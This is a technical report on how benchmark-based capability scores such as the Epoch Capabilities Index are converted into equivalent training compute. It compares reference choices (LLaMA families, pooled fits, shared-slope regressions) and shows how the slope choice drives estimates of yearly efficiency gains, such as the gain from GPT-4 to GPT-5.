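# Choosing the reference models when capability scores are converted into training compute

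## From a capability score to an amount of training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It has a natural unit and a true zero, so a run of 10^25 FLOP took ten times as much arithmetic as a run of 10^24. Capability has no natural unit or true zero, and researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme. Some researchers now merge the results of many benchmarks into one capability score per model. These scores rank models, but readers who don't already know the scale learn little from being told that OpenAI's GPT-5 is 20 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

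For this reason analysts often restate a score as compute. They pick a reference, meaning a set of models whose scores and training compute they know, and estimate how much compute that reference would need to reach the score in question. Suppose the reference would need 10^27 FLOP to match a new model's score, and the new model's developer used 10^26. The new model then took a tenth of the compute that the reference would need. A different reference would give a different figure, and would also change the yearly rates of progress that analysts derive from such figures.

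### How many benchmarks become one score

A single benchmark is a poor ruler over long periods. A bad model and a dreadful one both score 0%, a good model and an excellent one both score close to 100%, and, as Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out, models improve so quickly that they spend little time in between. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by fitting all the benchmarks together with one equation:

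score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it should score 88%.

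The slope α describes how wide a range of models a benchmark can tell apart. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, using the 130-to-150 scale explained in the next part. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, but only 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs (own arithmetic). The method therefore depends on overlap in which benchmarks the models were tested on. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if each shares benchmarks with other models. To maintain this overlap, they dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then searched for the values of C, D and α that best matched the observed scores.

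The fit used neither release dates nor training compute, so the analyst has to find any relation between score and compute afterwards, in a particular set of models.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that giving each model a single score is a simplification. Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which requires models to work with images. Converting a score into compute has the same limitation. It estimates how much compute the reference model would need to match another model's overall score, but a reference model with that much compute might still be worse at programming.

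### Fixing the scale

The equation does not determine the zero or the unit of C, so both have to be set by convention. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty does not change the predicted scores, because capability and difficulty enter the equation only through the difference C − D. Doubling every C and every D while halving every α does not change the scores either.

Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. On this scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. The public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from the same line of work and includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. For the ECI, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the raw results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch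 AI calls the scale arbitrary and says that it may revisit the two calibration points.

The two published scales are related approximately linearly, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. A gap of 0.84 on the paper's scale corresponds to 20 points on the ECI, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points (own arithmetic). The conversion can't be exact, because the two fits used different data and statistical methods, but it is reasonably accurate for models that weren't used in the calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 1.60 in the paper, which converts to about 125 on the ECI, and Epoch AI's table lists it at 126.2. OpenAI's o3 scores 2.51, which converts to about 146.7, and the table lists it at 147.1.

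The literature uses the word "anchor" both for the models that fix the ECI scale and for the compute reference, but the two are unrelated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 fix the numbers on the ECI scale, which doesn't require knowing how much compute went into either of them. If Epoch AI swapped them for two other models, every score would change but every ratio of compute would stay the same (the algebra is below). The compute reference supplies the exchange rate between points and FLOP, and swapping it does change the ratios.

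Epoch AI holds that a jump of 10 points on the scale should in theory be as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that this even spacing comes from the choice of the S-curve. Other curves would space the models differently, and the benchmark data can hardly decide between them. In a comparison the essay cites, the logistic curve and a straight line with clipped ends fitted almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868. Its author grants that a different curve would mostly change the fine detail, not the broad picture.

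I think of no better argument for converting scores into compute than this complaint, oddly enough.

If a reference model has exactly the score in question, the equivalent compute is the amount that model used. This match requires only that the scale rank models in the right order, so changing the spacing between scores doesn't affect it as long as the order stays the same. But in practice the analyst nearly always draws a line through the reference models and extends it beyond them, and the result then depends on the spacing too.

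### The conversion

Ho and colleagues relate score to compute with a straight line:

C = k ln F + b

F is training compute in FLOP and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope k is the number of points that the reference gains when its compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.72. With a slope of 4 ECI points, doubling the compute adds 2.8 points and multiplying it by ten adds 9.2. The constant b is the level, and a reference with a higher level reaches a better score at equal compute. Turning the line round gives the equivalent compute of a model with score C:

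equivalent compute = exp((C − b)/k)

The literature often calls this effective compute. Dividing it by the compute the developer actually used gives the efficiency multiplier. A model on the reference's line has a multiplier of 1, and a model with a multiplier of 30 reached its score with a thirtieth of the compute the reference would need. Because the multiplier is a ratio of compute, a multiplier of 30 doesn't mean that the model is 30 times as capable. The essay on the missing y-axis makes the same point about effective compute in general.

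The straight line is an assumption. Ho and colleagues expect it to hold among models with the same algorithms and data, but they note in an appendix that the true relation might not be linear. Each of their families has four models, which is too few to rule out a slight curve. The models also cover a narrow range of scores. In Epoch AI's table, the four models of Meta's first LLaMA family run from 96.0 to 109.7, a span of 14 points, while GPT-5 is 40 points above the best of them. A curve too slight to notice over 14 points could greatly change the compute estimate over the next 40.

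The conversion also magnifies errors in the score. Epoch AI gives GPT-4's score a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. At a slope of 4, the equivalent compute at the top of that interval is ten times that at the bottom (own arithmetic). The two calibration models have no interval only because Epoch AI fixes their scores and expresses the other models' uncertainty relative to them.

### Why the level cancels and the slope does not

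Take two models with scores C₁ and C₂ and convert both on the same reference. The ratio of their equivalent compute is

exp((C₂ − b)/k) ÷ exp((C₁ − b)/k) = exp((C₂ − C₁)/k) = exp(ΔC/k)

The level b has dropped out. The slope k is still there, and it sits in the exponent.

This example uses three invented references, P, Q and R. P and Q have the same slope, while P and R have the same starting point but different slopes. The two models to convert have scores of 130 and 150. All figures are this report's own calculations.

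| Invented reference | Score at 10^24 FLOP | Slope k | Equivalent compute, score 130 | Equivalent compute, score 150 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 110 | 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 148 |
| Q | 118 | 4 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^27 | 148 |
| R | 110 | 5 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^27 | 55 |

Q, the better recipe of the first pair, scores 8 points more than P at equal compute, so it needs 7.4 times less compute to reach any given score. Both of its compute equivalents are therefore 7.4 times smaller than P's, and the ratio between them is still 148. R starts from the same point as P but gains 5 points for the same increase in compute that gains P 4, and this difference alone reduces the ratio to 55.

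Suppose the developer of the earlier model used 10^25 FLOP and the developer of the later one used 5 × 10^25. The efficiency multipliers are then 15 and 440 on P, 2 and 60 on Q, and 5.5 and 60 on R. The multiplier grows about 30-fold on both P and Q, and 11-fold on R. Q and R give the same multiplier for the later model, but their estimates of how much efficiency improved differ by a factor of almost three. The level of the reference therefore has a large effect on the multiplier for a single model, but no effect on the ratio between two models' multipliers on the same reference.

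An error in the slope matters more when the models' scores are further apart. For a gap of 5 points, slopes of 4 and 5 give similar compute ratios, 3.5 and 2.7. For a gap of 40 points, they give about 22,000 and 3,000.

Rescaling the scores doesn't change the compute ratio, because multiplying every score by a constant multiplies both ΔC and k by that constant and leaves ΔC/k the same. In the units of the Rosetta Stone paper, the gap between the two models is 0.84 instead of 20, and the slope is 0.168 instead of 4 (0.168 is also the average that Ho and colleagues fitted to three LLaMA families). The compute ratio is exp(5), or about 148, on both scales.

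The reference's level cancels only if both models are converted through the same reference, since the levels of two different references need not cancel. The cancellation also depends on the shape of the relation between score and compute. On a straight line, a reference that scores a constant number of points higher also needs a constant fraction of the compute at every score, and this advantage drops out of the ratio. On a curve, the two kinds of advantage are different, and only the constant fraction of compute drops out. They also stop being equivalent when a new recipe changes the slope, because the fraction of compute it saves then depends on the amount of compute.

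An analyst who wants a ratio therefore has to decide which models' slope to use. One option is the slope of a single model family with a fixed training recipe, whose members share algorithms, data and settings but differ in size and compute. The analyst can use it to estimate how much compute that recipe would need to match a later model. Another option is to pool all the models of a period, which gives an estimate of how much compute developers of that time, with their mixture of recipes, would typically have needed. A third is to fit a line through the current frontier, the models that had the highest score when they came out. This gives an estimate of how much compute the leading developers would need to reach a given score if they continued on their present path.

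## Taking one training recipe as the reference

The simplest reference is a single model family. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) calls a model's equivalent compute on such a reference its f-equivalent FLOPs, where f stands for the family. The measure was a by-product of an attempt to predict how well large models would do on difficult tasks. Such predictions normally require training models at many scales, which most researchers can't afford. Developers of open families publish their finished models, but each family typically has only three to five sizes. Ruan and colleagues therefore looked for a way to use many families together, even though some gain much more capability from the same compute than others.

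### Restating every model in Llama-2 FLOPs

The data cover 77 base models from 21 families. Base models have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions. Each model has results on eight benchmarks, including MMLU (general knowledge), HellaSwag (commonsense reasoning) and HumanEval (programming). A principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of these results that vary most from model to model. The first component is roughly an average of all the benchmarks and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. The first three together account for about 97%.

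The next step was to relate these components to training compute. Ruan and colleagues estimated compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. The smallest model of Meta's LLaMA 2 family has 7 billion parameters and saw 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Within each family that kept to a controlled recipe, the first component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9. (R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.)

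That threshold is less demanding for small families, which can pass it even when their trend visibly bends. If three models are equally spaced in log compute and the middle one has made a quarter of the total gain, instead of the half expected on a straight line, the R² is still 0.92 (own arithmetic).

Finally, Ruan and colleagues combined the three components into one number, P, with weights chosen to predict a particular task. Within the reference family, P = w ln C + b, where C is training compute. Solving this equation for C gives the f-equivalent FLOPs of any model from its P, as in the earlier conversion, with P as the score and w as the slope. But the weights in P depend on the task, so the same model can have one equivalent compute for arithmetic and another for programming.

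A simplified example with their data shows how large the difference can be. Microsoft's Phi-2 took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train. To find the LLaMA 2 compute that matches its score, this example undoes the S-curve and draws a line through the smallest and largest LLaMA 2 models, separately for each benchmark. On MMLU, Phi-2 matches a LLaMA 2 model trained with 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an efficiency multiplier of 12. On HellaSwag, it matches one trained with 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP, a multiplier of 2 (own arithmetic).

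Ruan and colleagues chose LLaMA 2 because they considered it the most representative and widely used open model at the time. They don't argue that its line is straighter or better measured than those of other families, and they didn't need to, because converting P into LLaMA 2 compute only relabels the horizontal axis of a graph. Their predictions would have been the same with any other family. The choice matters when someone reads the labels as amounts of compute and divides one by another. The slope w is in the exponent of that ratio, and it is fitted to only three LLaMA 2 models, whose compute spans a factor of ten.

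Their successful predictions don't settle this either. They fitted their curves to weaker models, used them to predict stronger ones, and later checked preregistered predictions against new releases. The benchmark components predicted performance on other tasks well, and much better than training compute did. That is good evidence that benchmark results can predict other benchmark results, but converting them to compute depends on the lines within families, which have far fewer points.

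Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that scale dominates language model performance so heavily that the principal component is a proxy for scale. If the component reflected only scale, it would understate the difference between a good recipe and a poor one at the same size, and multipliers would come out too close to 1. I doubt the problem is that severe, since the Phi models stand out clearly from the rest when Ruan and colleagues plot the first component against compute.

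### Slopes from Meta's families and from Qwen 2.5

Ho and colleagues fitted lines within families for a different reason, to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. Developers have increased compute and improved their methods at the same time. A line fitted to models from different years is therefore too steep, because some of the gains came from better methods. In principle, fitting only models with the same recipe avoids this problem.

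The paper has enough data for three model families, all Meta's. The table gives each family's slope in the paper's units, along with the yearly efficiency gain, the factor by which the compute needed for a given score falls each year. The gains are for models that had the highest score when they came out. I calculated the last column, which converts the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 into training compute.

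| Reference | Slope k | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval | GPT-4 to GPT-5, ratio of equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2 to 10 | 340 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1 to 10 | 190 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7 to 50 | 6,300 |
| Mean of the three slopes | 0.168 | 6× | 1 to 50 (range across families) | 520 |
| Qwen 2.5 (distilled models admitted) | 0.15 | 8× | 4 to 20 | 1,100 |

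A low slope raises the yearly gain in two ways. First, less of the rise in frontier scores is attributed to extra compute and more to better methods. The level b rises by 0.40 a year with LLaMA 3.1's slope and by 0.26 with LLaMA 2's higher slope. Second, Ho and colleagues divide that rise by the slope and exponentiate, so a low slope raises the result again.

The intervals for the individual families are too narrow because they reflect the scatter of frontier models around the trend in b over time, but not the uncertainty in k. Ho and colleagues count only four models in each family from which k is estimated (Meta's own paper lists only three sizes of LLaMA 3.1, so the identity of the fourth is unclear), and they attribute most of the overall range of 1 to 50 to the uncertainty in k.

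Ho and colleagues leave distilled models, which learned partly from the outputs of a larger model, out of their main analysis. Some of a distilled model's score therefore comes from compute that went into the larger model. But developers often don't disclose distillation, and Ho and colleagues think even OpenAI's o3, a frontier model in its day, may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. They therefore repeated the analysis with distilled models included, which gave them enough data for one more model family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

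The mean slope fell from 0.168 to 0.1625, and the central gain fell from about 6× to about 5×. Among the Meta families, only LLaMA 2's gain changed, from 4× to 3×. Qwen 2.5's slope falls inside the range of the other three families, which is mildly reassuring because it is the only one of the four that Meta didn't train, but it doesn't narrow that range.

### GPT-4 to GPT-5 on each family

On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a gap of 1.05. With LLaMA's slope of 0.18, the LLaMA recipe would need exp(1.05 ÷ 0.18), or about 340, times as much compute to match GPT-5 as to match GPT-4. The ratio is 190 with LLaMA 2's slope and 6,300 with LLaMA 3.1's.

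The growth in the efficiency multiplier also depends on how much compute OpenAI used. If GPT-5 had taken three times as much as GPT-4 (an invented figure), the multiplier would have grown 110-fold with LLaMA as the reference, 60-fold with LLaMA 2 and 2,100-fold with LLaMA 3.1. The actual compute is the same whichever reference the analyst picks, so the multiplier's growth differs between LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 by the same factor of 33.

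The slopes are rounded, so one printed as 0.12 could be anything from 0.115 to 0.125. That range alone puts the ratio on LLaMA 3.1 anywhere between 4,400 and 9,200.

Averaging the three slopes gives 520, but none of the three families has that slope, so the figure doesn't show how much compute a particular recipe would need. The result also depends on what the analyst averages. Averaging the logarithms of the three ratios instead gives 740. I'd rather see the family results side by side than either average.

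The public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows a rough check on how well four models determine a slope. The first LLaMA family spans 13.7 points in Epoch AI's table, and Ruan and colleagues estimate that its compute runs from 4.0 × 10^22 to 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The slope between the end points is therefore 5.2 ECI points for each factor of e in compute, whereas the slope of 0.18 translates into 4.3. With the steeper slope, the 23.8 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 in the public table correspond to a compute ratio of about 90 instead of 340 (own arithmetic). A line through two end points is a crude fit, and the two sets of scores come from different fits, but the ratios differ almost fourfold even though the model family is the same.

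GPT-5's score comes from a setting where the model does a lot of computation while it answers, which the LLaMA models don't do. Whichever family is the reference, the conversion expresses the whole gain as training compute, including whatever part comes from the extra computation at answering time.

### Why LLaMA 3.1 gives such a different answer

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of LLaMA 3.1 because its low slope implies efficiency gains well above the central estimates of earlier research, and they don't know why the slope is low. As far as they know, Meta didn't distil the smaller models. They kept the family because they had no strong reason to drop it.

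*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) contains a possible explanation. It describes three models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Meta used the largest to improve the smaller ones during post-training, the stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and picks up specific skills. This may not count as distillation in Ho and colleagues' sense, but it similarly raises the small models' scores with compute that isn't counted in their own totals. Those higher scores raise the low end of the line and make its slope shallower.

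A little help from a teacher model would be enough to matter. If a family had LLaMA 2's slope and a tenfold range of compute, and a teacher raised the smallest member's score by 0.1 (about 2.4 ECI points), the slope would fall from 0.20 to 0.16. The estimated compute ratio between GPT-5 and GPT-4 would then rise from 190 to about 820 (own arithmetic, using a line through only the smallest and largest members).

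The Llama Team also trained the smaller models for much longer than is compute-optimal, that is, past the point that gives the best result for a fixed amount of training compute. A developer may want this because a small model is cheaper to run. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter and the 405-billion-parameter model on 39 (own arithmetic). This difference should make the slope steeper, because a small model trained past the optimum scores lower than a compute-optimal model trained with the same compute, which lowers the low end of the line. Long training therefore shouldn't explain the low slope and, if anything, hides part of whatever flattened the line.

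Another possible explanation for LLaMA 3.1's lower slope is that the relation between score and compute is curved. LLaMA and LLaMA 2 cover roughly 4 × 10^22 to 8 × 10^23 FLOP, while LLaMA 3.1 covers 7 × 10^23 to 3.8 × 10^25. If every recipe gains less from each further tenfold increase in compute, a family that starts where the others stop will have a lower slope even if nothing went wrong with it. In that case, LLaMA 3.1 would be the more relevant reference for a model like GPT-5, and the other two would be the doubtful ones. The published data can't distinguish this explanation from help from the larger model, and the two imply opposite decisions about whether to keep LLaMA 3.1 as a reference.

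A commenter under the forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* says the 405-billion-parameter model is widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for poor algorithmic efficiency. This affects the slope only if the largest model is less efficient than the others in its family. Equal inefficiency across the family would lower only the level, which cancels from the ratio. The Llama Team's own experiments suggest that the 405-billion-parameter model is close to the compute-optimal size for its budget, so at least its size doesn't seem to make it inefficient.

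### What to look for in a family

The analyst needs to know the training compute of every reference model, which excludes most closed models. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that compute figures for closed models are scarce, especially for recent ones, and that their developers pay less attention to models with little training compute. Open models can lack compute figures too. Ruan and colleagues had none for Mistral 7B and Mixtral.

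An error in the recorded compute of one model changes the slope of the family's line, whereas an error shared by all members changes only its level. A wide range of model sizes is the best protection against errors in single models. If Meta had used twice the recorded compute on the smallest LLaMA 2 model, the family would span a factor of 5 instead of 10, its slope would be 0.29 instead of 0.20, and the estimated compute ratio between GPT-5 and GPT-4 would be 39 instead of 190. In a family with the same original slope that spanned a factor of 170, the same mistake would lower the ratio only to 94 (own arithmetic, again from the end points).

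It is hard to keep one recipe across a wide range of compute. Qwen1.5, released by Alibaba in 2024, has seven sizes that span a 180-fold range of compute and score from 39% to 77% on MMLU. But the three smallest models were trained on 2.4 trillion tokens each, the next three on 4 trillion, and the largest on 3 trillion. Keeping only the three models trained on 4 trillion tokens makes the recipe more uniform but reduces the compute range to less than fivefold (own arithmetic).

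The direction of the error depends on which models in the family had the better training recipe. If a developer trains its largest model on cleaner data than its small ones, the gain from the data is attributed to compute, so the slope is too steep and the equivalent compute of later models is too low. A better recipe for the small models has the opposite effect, as with LLaMA 3.1. Ruan and colleagues list differences in efficiency within a family as a limitation of their method.

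The same recipe can also help small models more than large ones. The Llama Team tried including the practice problems that accompany GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, in the last stage of training. This improved the 8-billion-parameter model's score on held-out problems by 24%, but the 405-billion-parameter model barely improved. Meta kept such practice sets out of the data for the released models, so this doesn't explain LLaMA 3.1's slope.

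Distillation and synthetic data (training text written by other models) are difficult to rule out. Ruan and colleagues found that the Phi family performed far better for its training compute than the other families, and they attributed this to the compute used to generate its training data, which their totals leave out. This missing compute accounts for part of Phi-2's multiplier of 12 on MMLU. If every member of a family had the same proportional help, only the level would be wrong, but people outside the developer usually can't check whether this is the case.

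Benchmark coverage is the easiest requirement to overlook. According to another comment in the ECI discussion, Epoch AI's coverage of small models is spottier because evaluators prioritize the frontier. The benchmarks also have to be of the right difficulty. Pythia, an open research family, has on paper the cleanest recipe in the collection, with eight sizes all trained on the same 0.3 trillion tokens and a 170-fold range of compute. But on MMLU its smallest model scores 25.3% and its largest 25.6%, when guessing gives 25%. HellaSwag does separate the models, with scores from 27% to 70%, so an analyst could fit a slope to Pythia on easy benchmarks, but would then have to extrapolate it a very long way to reach a current model.

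With suitable model families, an analyst can compare recipes directly by measuring how much less compute one family needs than another to reach the same score. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* does this on HellaSwag with three families, among them Gopher (2021) and Cerebras-GPT (2023), each trained with a fixed recipe at several sizes. The claimed saving is more than tenfold without distillation or synthetic data. Both sides of the comparison come from actual models, so it involves much less extrapolation, but it covers only one benchmark and can't extend past the score at which that benchmark saturates.

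### Far above the family's largest member

GPT-5 scores far above every model in the LLaMA families. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* puts the 405-billion-parameter model at 128 on the ECI, 22 points below GPT-5. On LLaMA 3.1's slope, closing that gap would take about 2,200 times that model's training compute, or 8 × 10^28 FLOP, whereas compute within the family varies by a factor of 53. For the first LLaMA family, the gap is 40 points. Closing it with that family's recipe would take 12,000 times the compute of its largest model, or about 7 × 10^27 FLOP, whereas compute within the family varies by a factor of 14 (own arithmetic, with the paper's slopes converted to ECI points).

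Taken literally, the two totals mean that Meta's early-2023 recipe would reach GPT-5's score with about a thirteenth of the compute that its mid-2024 recipe would need. At small scale the newer recipe is ahead, by about 6 points at the compute of the 8-billion model. But its line is flatter, and the two lines cross at almost exactly the compute of the 405-billion model, where the old recipe would score 127.9 (own arithmetic). I find it very hard to believe that the first LLaMA recipe, run at 70 times the compute of its largest model, would have matched Llama 3.1-405B. The old line probably flattens long before that point, though a poor slope estimate for either family could also produce the crossing.

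There's a theoretical reason to expect a bend. Ruan and colleagues quote a common formula for a model's prediction error, L:

L(N, D) = a/N^α + b/D^β + e

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to data (this b is unrelated to the level). Adding parameters shrinks only the first term. If D stays fixed, the error can't fall below b/D^β + e, however much compute goes into the run.

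The models in the LLaMA families differ mostly in parameter count, N. The first family was trained on 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens, and spending 7 × 10^27 FLOP on 1.4 trillion tokens would take a model with about 800 trillion parameters (own arithmetic). If "the same recipe" means the same data, the line must flatten, and the recipe may not match GPT-5 at any amount of compute. If it means the same methods with as much similar data as the budget calls for, a match may exist, but a slope fitted to models trained on nearly fixed data is the wrong one for finding it. Equivalent compute on a single family is well defined near the family's own scores and becomes less well defined the further a score is above them.

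Long extrapolation can work when the developer designs the model family for it. Before training its largest model, the Llama Team trained a series of small ones with budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and picked the best model size at each budget. It related compute to the probability that a model gives to correct answers, then related that probability to accuracy, adding some of the LLaMA 2 models for this second step. The forecast for the 405-billion-parameter model on ARC Challenge, a science benchmark, extrapolated across almost four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low. This was a lenient test, because the finished model scores about 97%, which left little room for the forecast to be too high. But the design is right, because it covers a wide range of compute, uses a sensible model size at every budget, and keeps the same data mix throughout.

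A family from 2025 or 2026 would start closer to current scores and so shorten the extrapolation, but its training compute would probably be harder to count. Ho and colleagues think that many recent models learned partly from synthetic data, in amounts that only the developers know, and the comment on open data lists the rewriting of training text by language models among the newer techniques. A recent family would serve better than LLaMA if its developer trained every size from scratch, published the compute used for both the training runs and any synthetic data, and had the small members tested as thoroughly as the large ones. Without the figure for synthetic data, the analyst would be replacing an extrapolation error with an error from uncounted compute, and could no longer tell how large either one is.

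## Taking the pooled models of a period as the reference

A model family gives a clean slope but only three or four data points. Pooling uses every model with a known score and known training compute, even if the models were trained with different recipes. The analyst then has dozens or hundreds of points, some from developers with good recipes and some from developers with poor ones.

### One line, or one line for each period

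Two procedures go by the name of pooling. A one-line fit draws a single line, C = k ln F + b, through all the models whatever their date. A shared-slope fit draws parallel lines, one for each period:

C = k ln F + b_t

Here t is the period. All periods share the slope k, but each has its own level b_t, so a general improvement in recipes raises the level. A single line fitted to all periods has no term for the date, so its slope includes part of the improvement.

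In an invented example, the true slope is 4 points for each factor of e in compute (9.2 points for each factor of ten), and recipes in the later period add 8 points at any amount of compute. Developers in the later period also use ten times as much compute as those in the earlier one. The table gives the scores of six models.

| Period | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
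| Earlier | 100.0 | 109.2 | 118.4 | no model |
| Later | no model | 117.2 | 126.4 | 135.6 |

A shared-slope fit recovers the slope of 4 and the 8-point gap between the earlier and later models exactly, and exp(8/4) gives the true compute saving of 7.4-fold. A one-line fit gives a slope of 4.9. The model with the least compute is an earlier one and the model with the most is a later one, so the line rises partly because of compute and partly because of the date. With this steeper slope, a 20-point gap converts to a 57-fold increase in compute instead of the true 148-fold. Measuring how far the later models lie above the earlier ones along the same line gives 5.8 points and a saving of only 3.2-fold (own arithmetic throughout).

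In general, the slope of a one-line fit is

k + Cov(ln F, b) / Var(ln F)

where b is the level of each model's recipe. The second term is zero if compute is unrelated to the quality of the recipe, for example if both periods cover the same range of compute. It is positive when better recipes and larger runs arrive together, as they mostly have. It can also be negative. If developers put their newest methods mainly into small, cheap models, a one-line fit makes the slope too shallow and overstates progress.

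The multiplier also has a different meaning when it is measured from a single line through the pooled models. Moving up that line means both more compute and a later date. The models' deviations above and below the line cancel out, so the pool's average log multiplier is zero by construction. A multiplier of 3 therefore means that a model is efficient compared with the whole pool, not with the models of any particular year.

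### 2.7-fold or 20-fold a year from the same data

Ho and colleagues tried both procedures in an appendix to the Rosetta Stone paper. A single line through all the models with compute estimates has a slope of 0.22 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.24), compared with an average of 0.168 within Meta's families. They expected this difference and warn that the pooled slope will be too high and the resulting estimate of progress too low, but they accept the bias because pooling lets them use many more models.

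They then kept the slope of 0.22, worked out each model's level b, and measured how fast b rose for the capability frontier and for the most efficient models, those with the highest b at the time.

Another appendix adds the release date to the regression:

C = k ln F + b(Y − Y₀)

Y is the release date in years, Y₀ is the earliest date in the data, and b is now the yearly rise in the level. This fit has a shared slope, with a smooth trend instead of separate periods. Ho and colleagues report b and the yearly gain but not the slope. I calculated that the slope must be about 0.12 for the two figures to agree (0.37 ÷ ln 20). I also calculated the last column.

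| Fit | Slope k | Yearly rise in level | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) | GPT-4 to GPT-5, ratio of equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line, capability frontier | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× (1.1 to 6.5) | 120 |
| One line, most efficient models | 0.22 | 0.27 | 3.5× (2.6 to 4.8) | 120 |
| Time trend, all models | about 0.12 | 0.37 | about 20× (7 to 40) | about 5,000 |

The one-line fit and the regression with a time trend give different results because training compute tends to rise with release date. The one-line fit attributes to compute the effect of everything that rises with it. The regression with a time trend has to separate the effects of compute and date, which is possible only if the data include models that break the pattern, such as small recent models and large old ones.

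The link between release date and compute needn't be strong. If both fits used the same models, the two slopes differ by b times the average delay in release date for each e-fold increase in compute. The difference of 0.10 requires an average delay of only about three months per e-fold increase (own arithmetic).

As with Meta's families, a lower slope raises the yearly gain twice over. From the frontier's 2.7× to the regression's 20×, the exponent Δb/k triples, from 1.0 to 3.0. The lower slope accounts for a factor of about 1.8 and the faster rise in the level for another 1.8. (Part of the faster rise may come from the choice of models, since the regression uses all of them and the 2.7× only the frontier.)

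Both accounts must add up to the same rise in frontier scores. On the family average, better recipes add 0.297 units a year and compute adds 0.168 for each factor of e. On the pooled slope, the figures are 0.21 and 0.22. The two totals agree if frontier compute grew about fivefold a year. Each is then 0.58 units a year, close to the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues measured directly (own arithmetic). The data therefore determine the total quite well, but not how much of it comes from compute and how much from recipes.

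I suspect the true value lies between the two results. The pooled slope is too high for the reason Ho and colleagues give, so 2.7× is too low. The regression's slope is probably too low, because errors in the compute estimates weaken the apparent effect of compute, and the regression attributes the missing part to release date. That would make 20× too high. The 6× from the family average falls in between. The regression's slope matches that of LLaMA 3.1, the family Ho and colleagues distrust, but noisy compute estimates could produce the same slope, so I wouldn't take the match as much of a defence of LLaMA 3.1.

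For the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the pooled slope gives a factor of exp(1.05/0.22), or about 120, which is lower than the 190 to 6,300 from Meta's families. The interval around the slope translates into a range of 80 to 250 (own arithmetic), but this covers only the scatter of the models around the line and not the bias.

### 809 models on one shared slope

The largest shared-slope fit so far comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They wanted to know how much of recent progress came from compute, how much from methods the whole field shares, and how much from know-how that individual developers keep to themselves. Their data cover 809 mostly open models from October 2022 to March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They left out reasoning models, which do much of their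 computation while answering, because the data have no figures for that computation.

Their equation is

logit(score) = β₀ + β log₁₀ F + δ_t + ν_j + ε

The logit, ln(y/(1 − y)), undoes the S-curve, so with a single benchmark the left-hand side serves as the capability score. β is the slope per tenfold increase in compute, δ_t is the level of the period, ν_j is the level of the developer, and ε is the residual for the individual model. There are three periods, and the base period runs from the fourth quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2023.

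The slope is 0.789, and the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) lies 0.692 above the base. A developer in the base period would therefore have needed 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5, times as much compute to reach the same MMLU-Pro score. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the compute needed fell roughly 3.4-fold a year (own arithmetic). On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the same method gives 11-fold.

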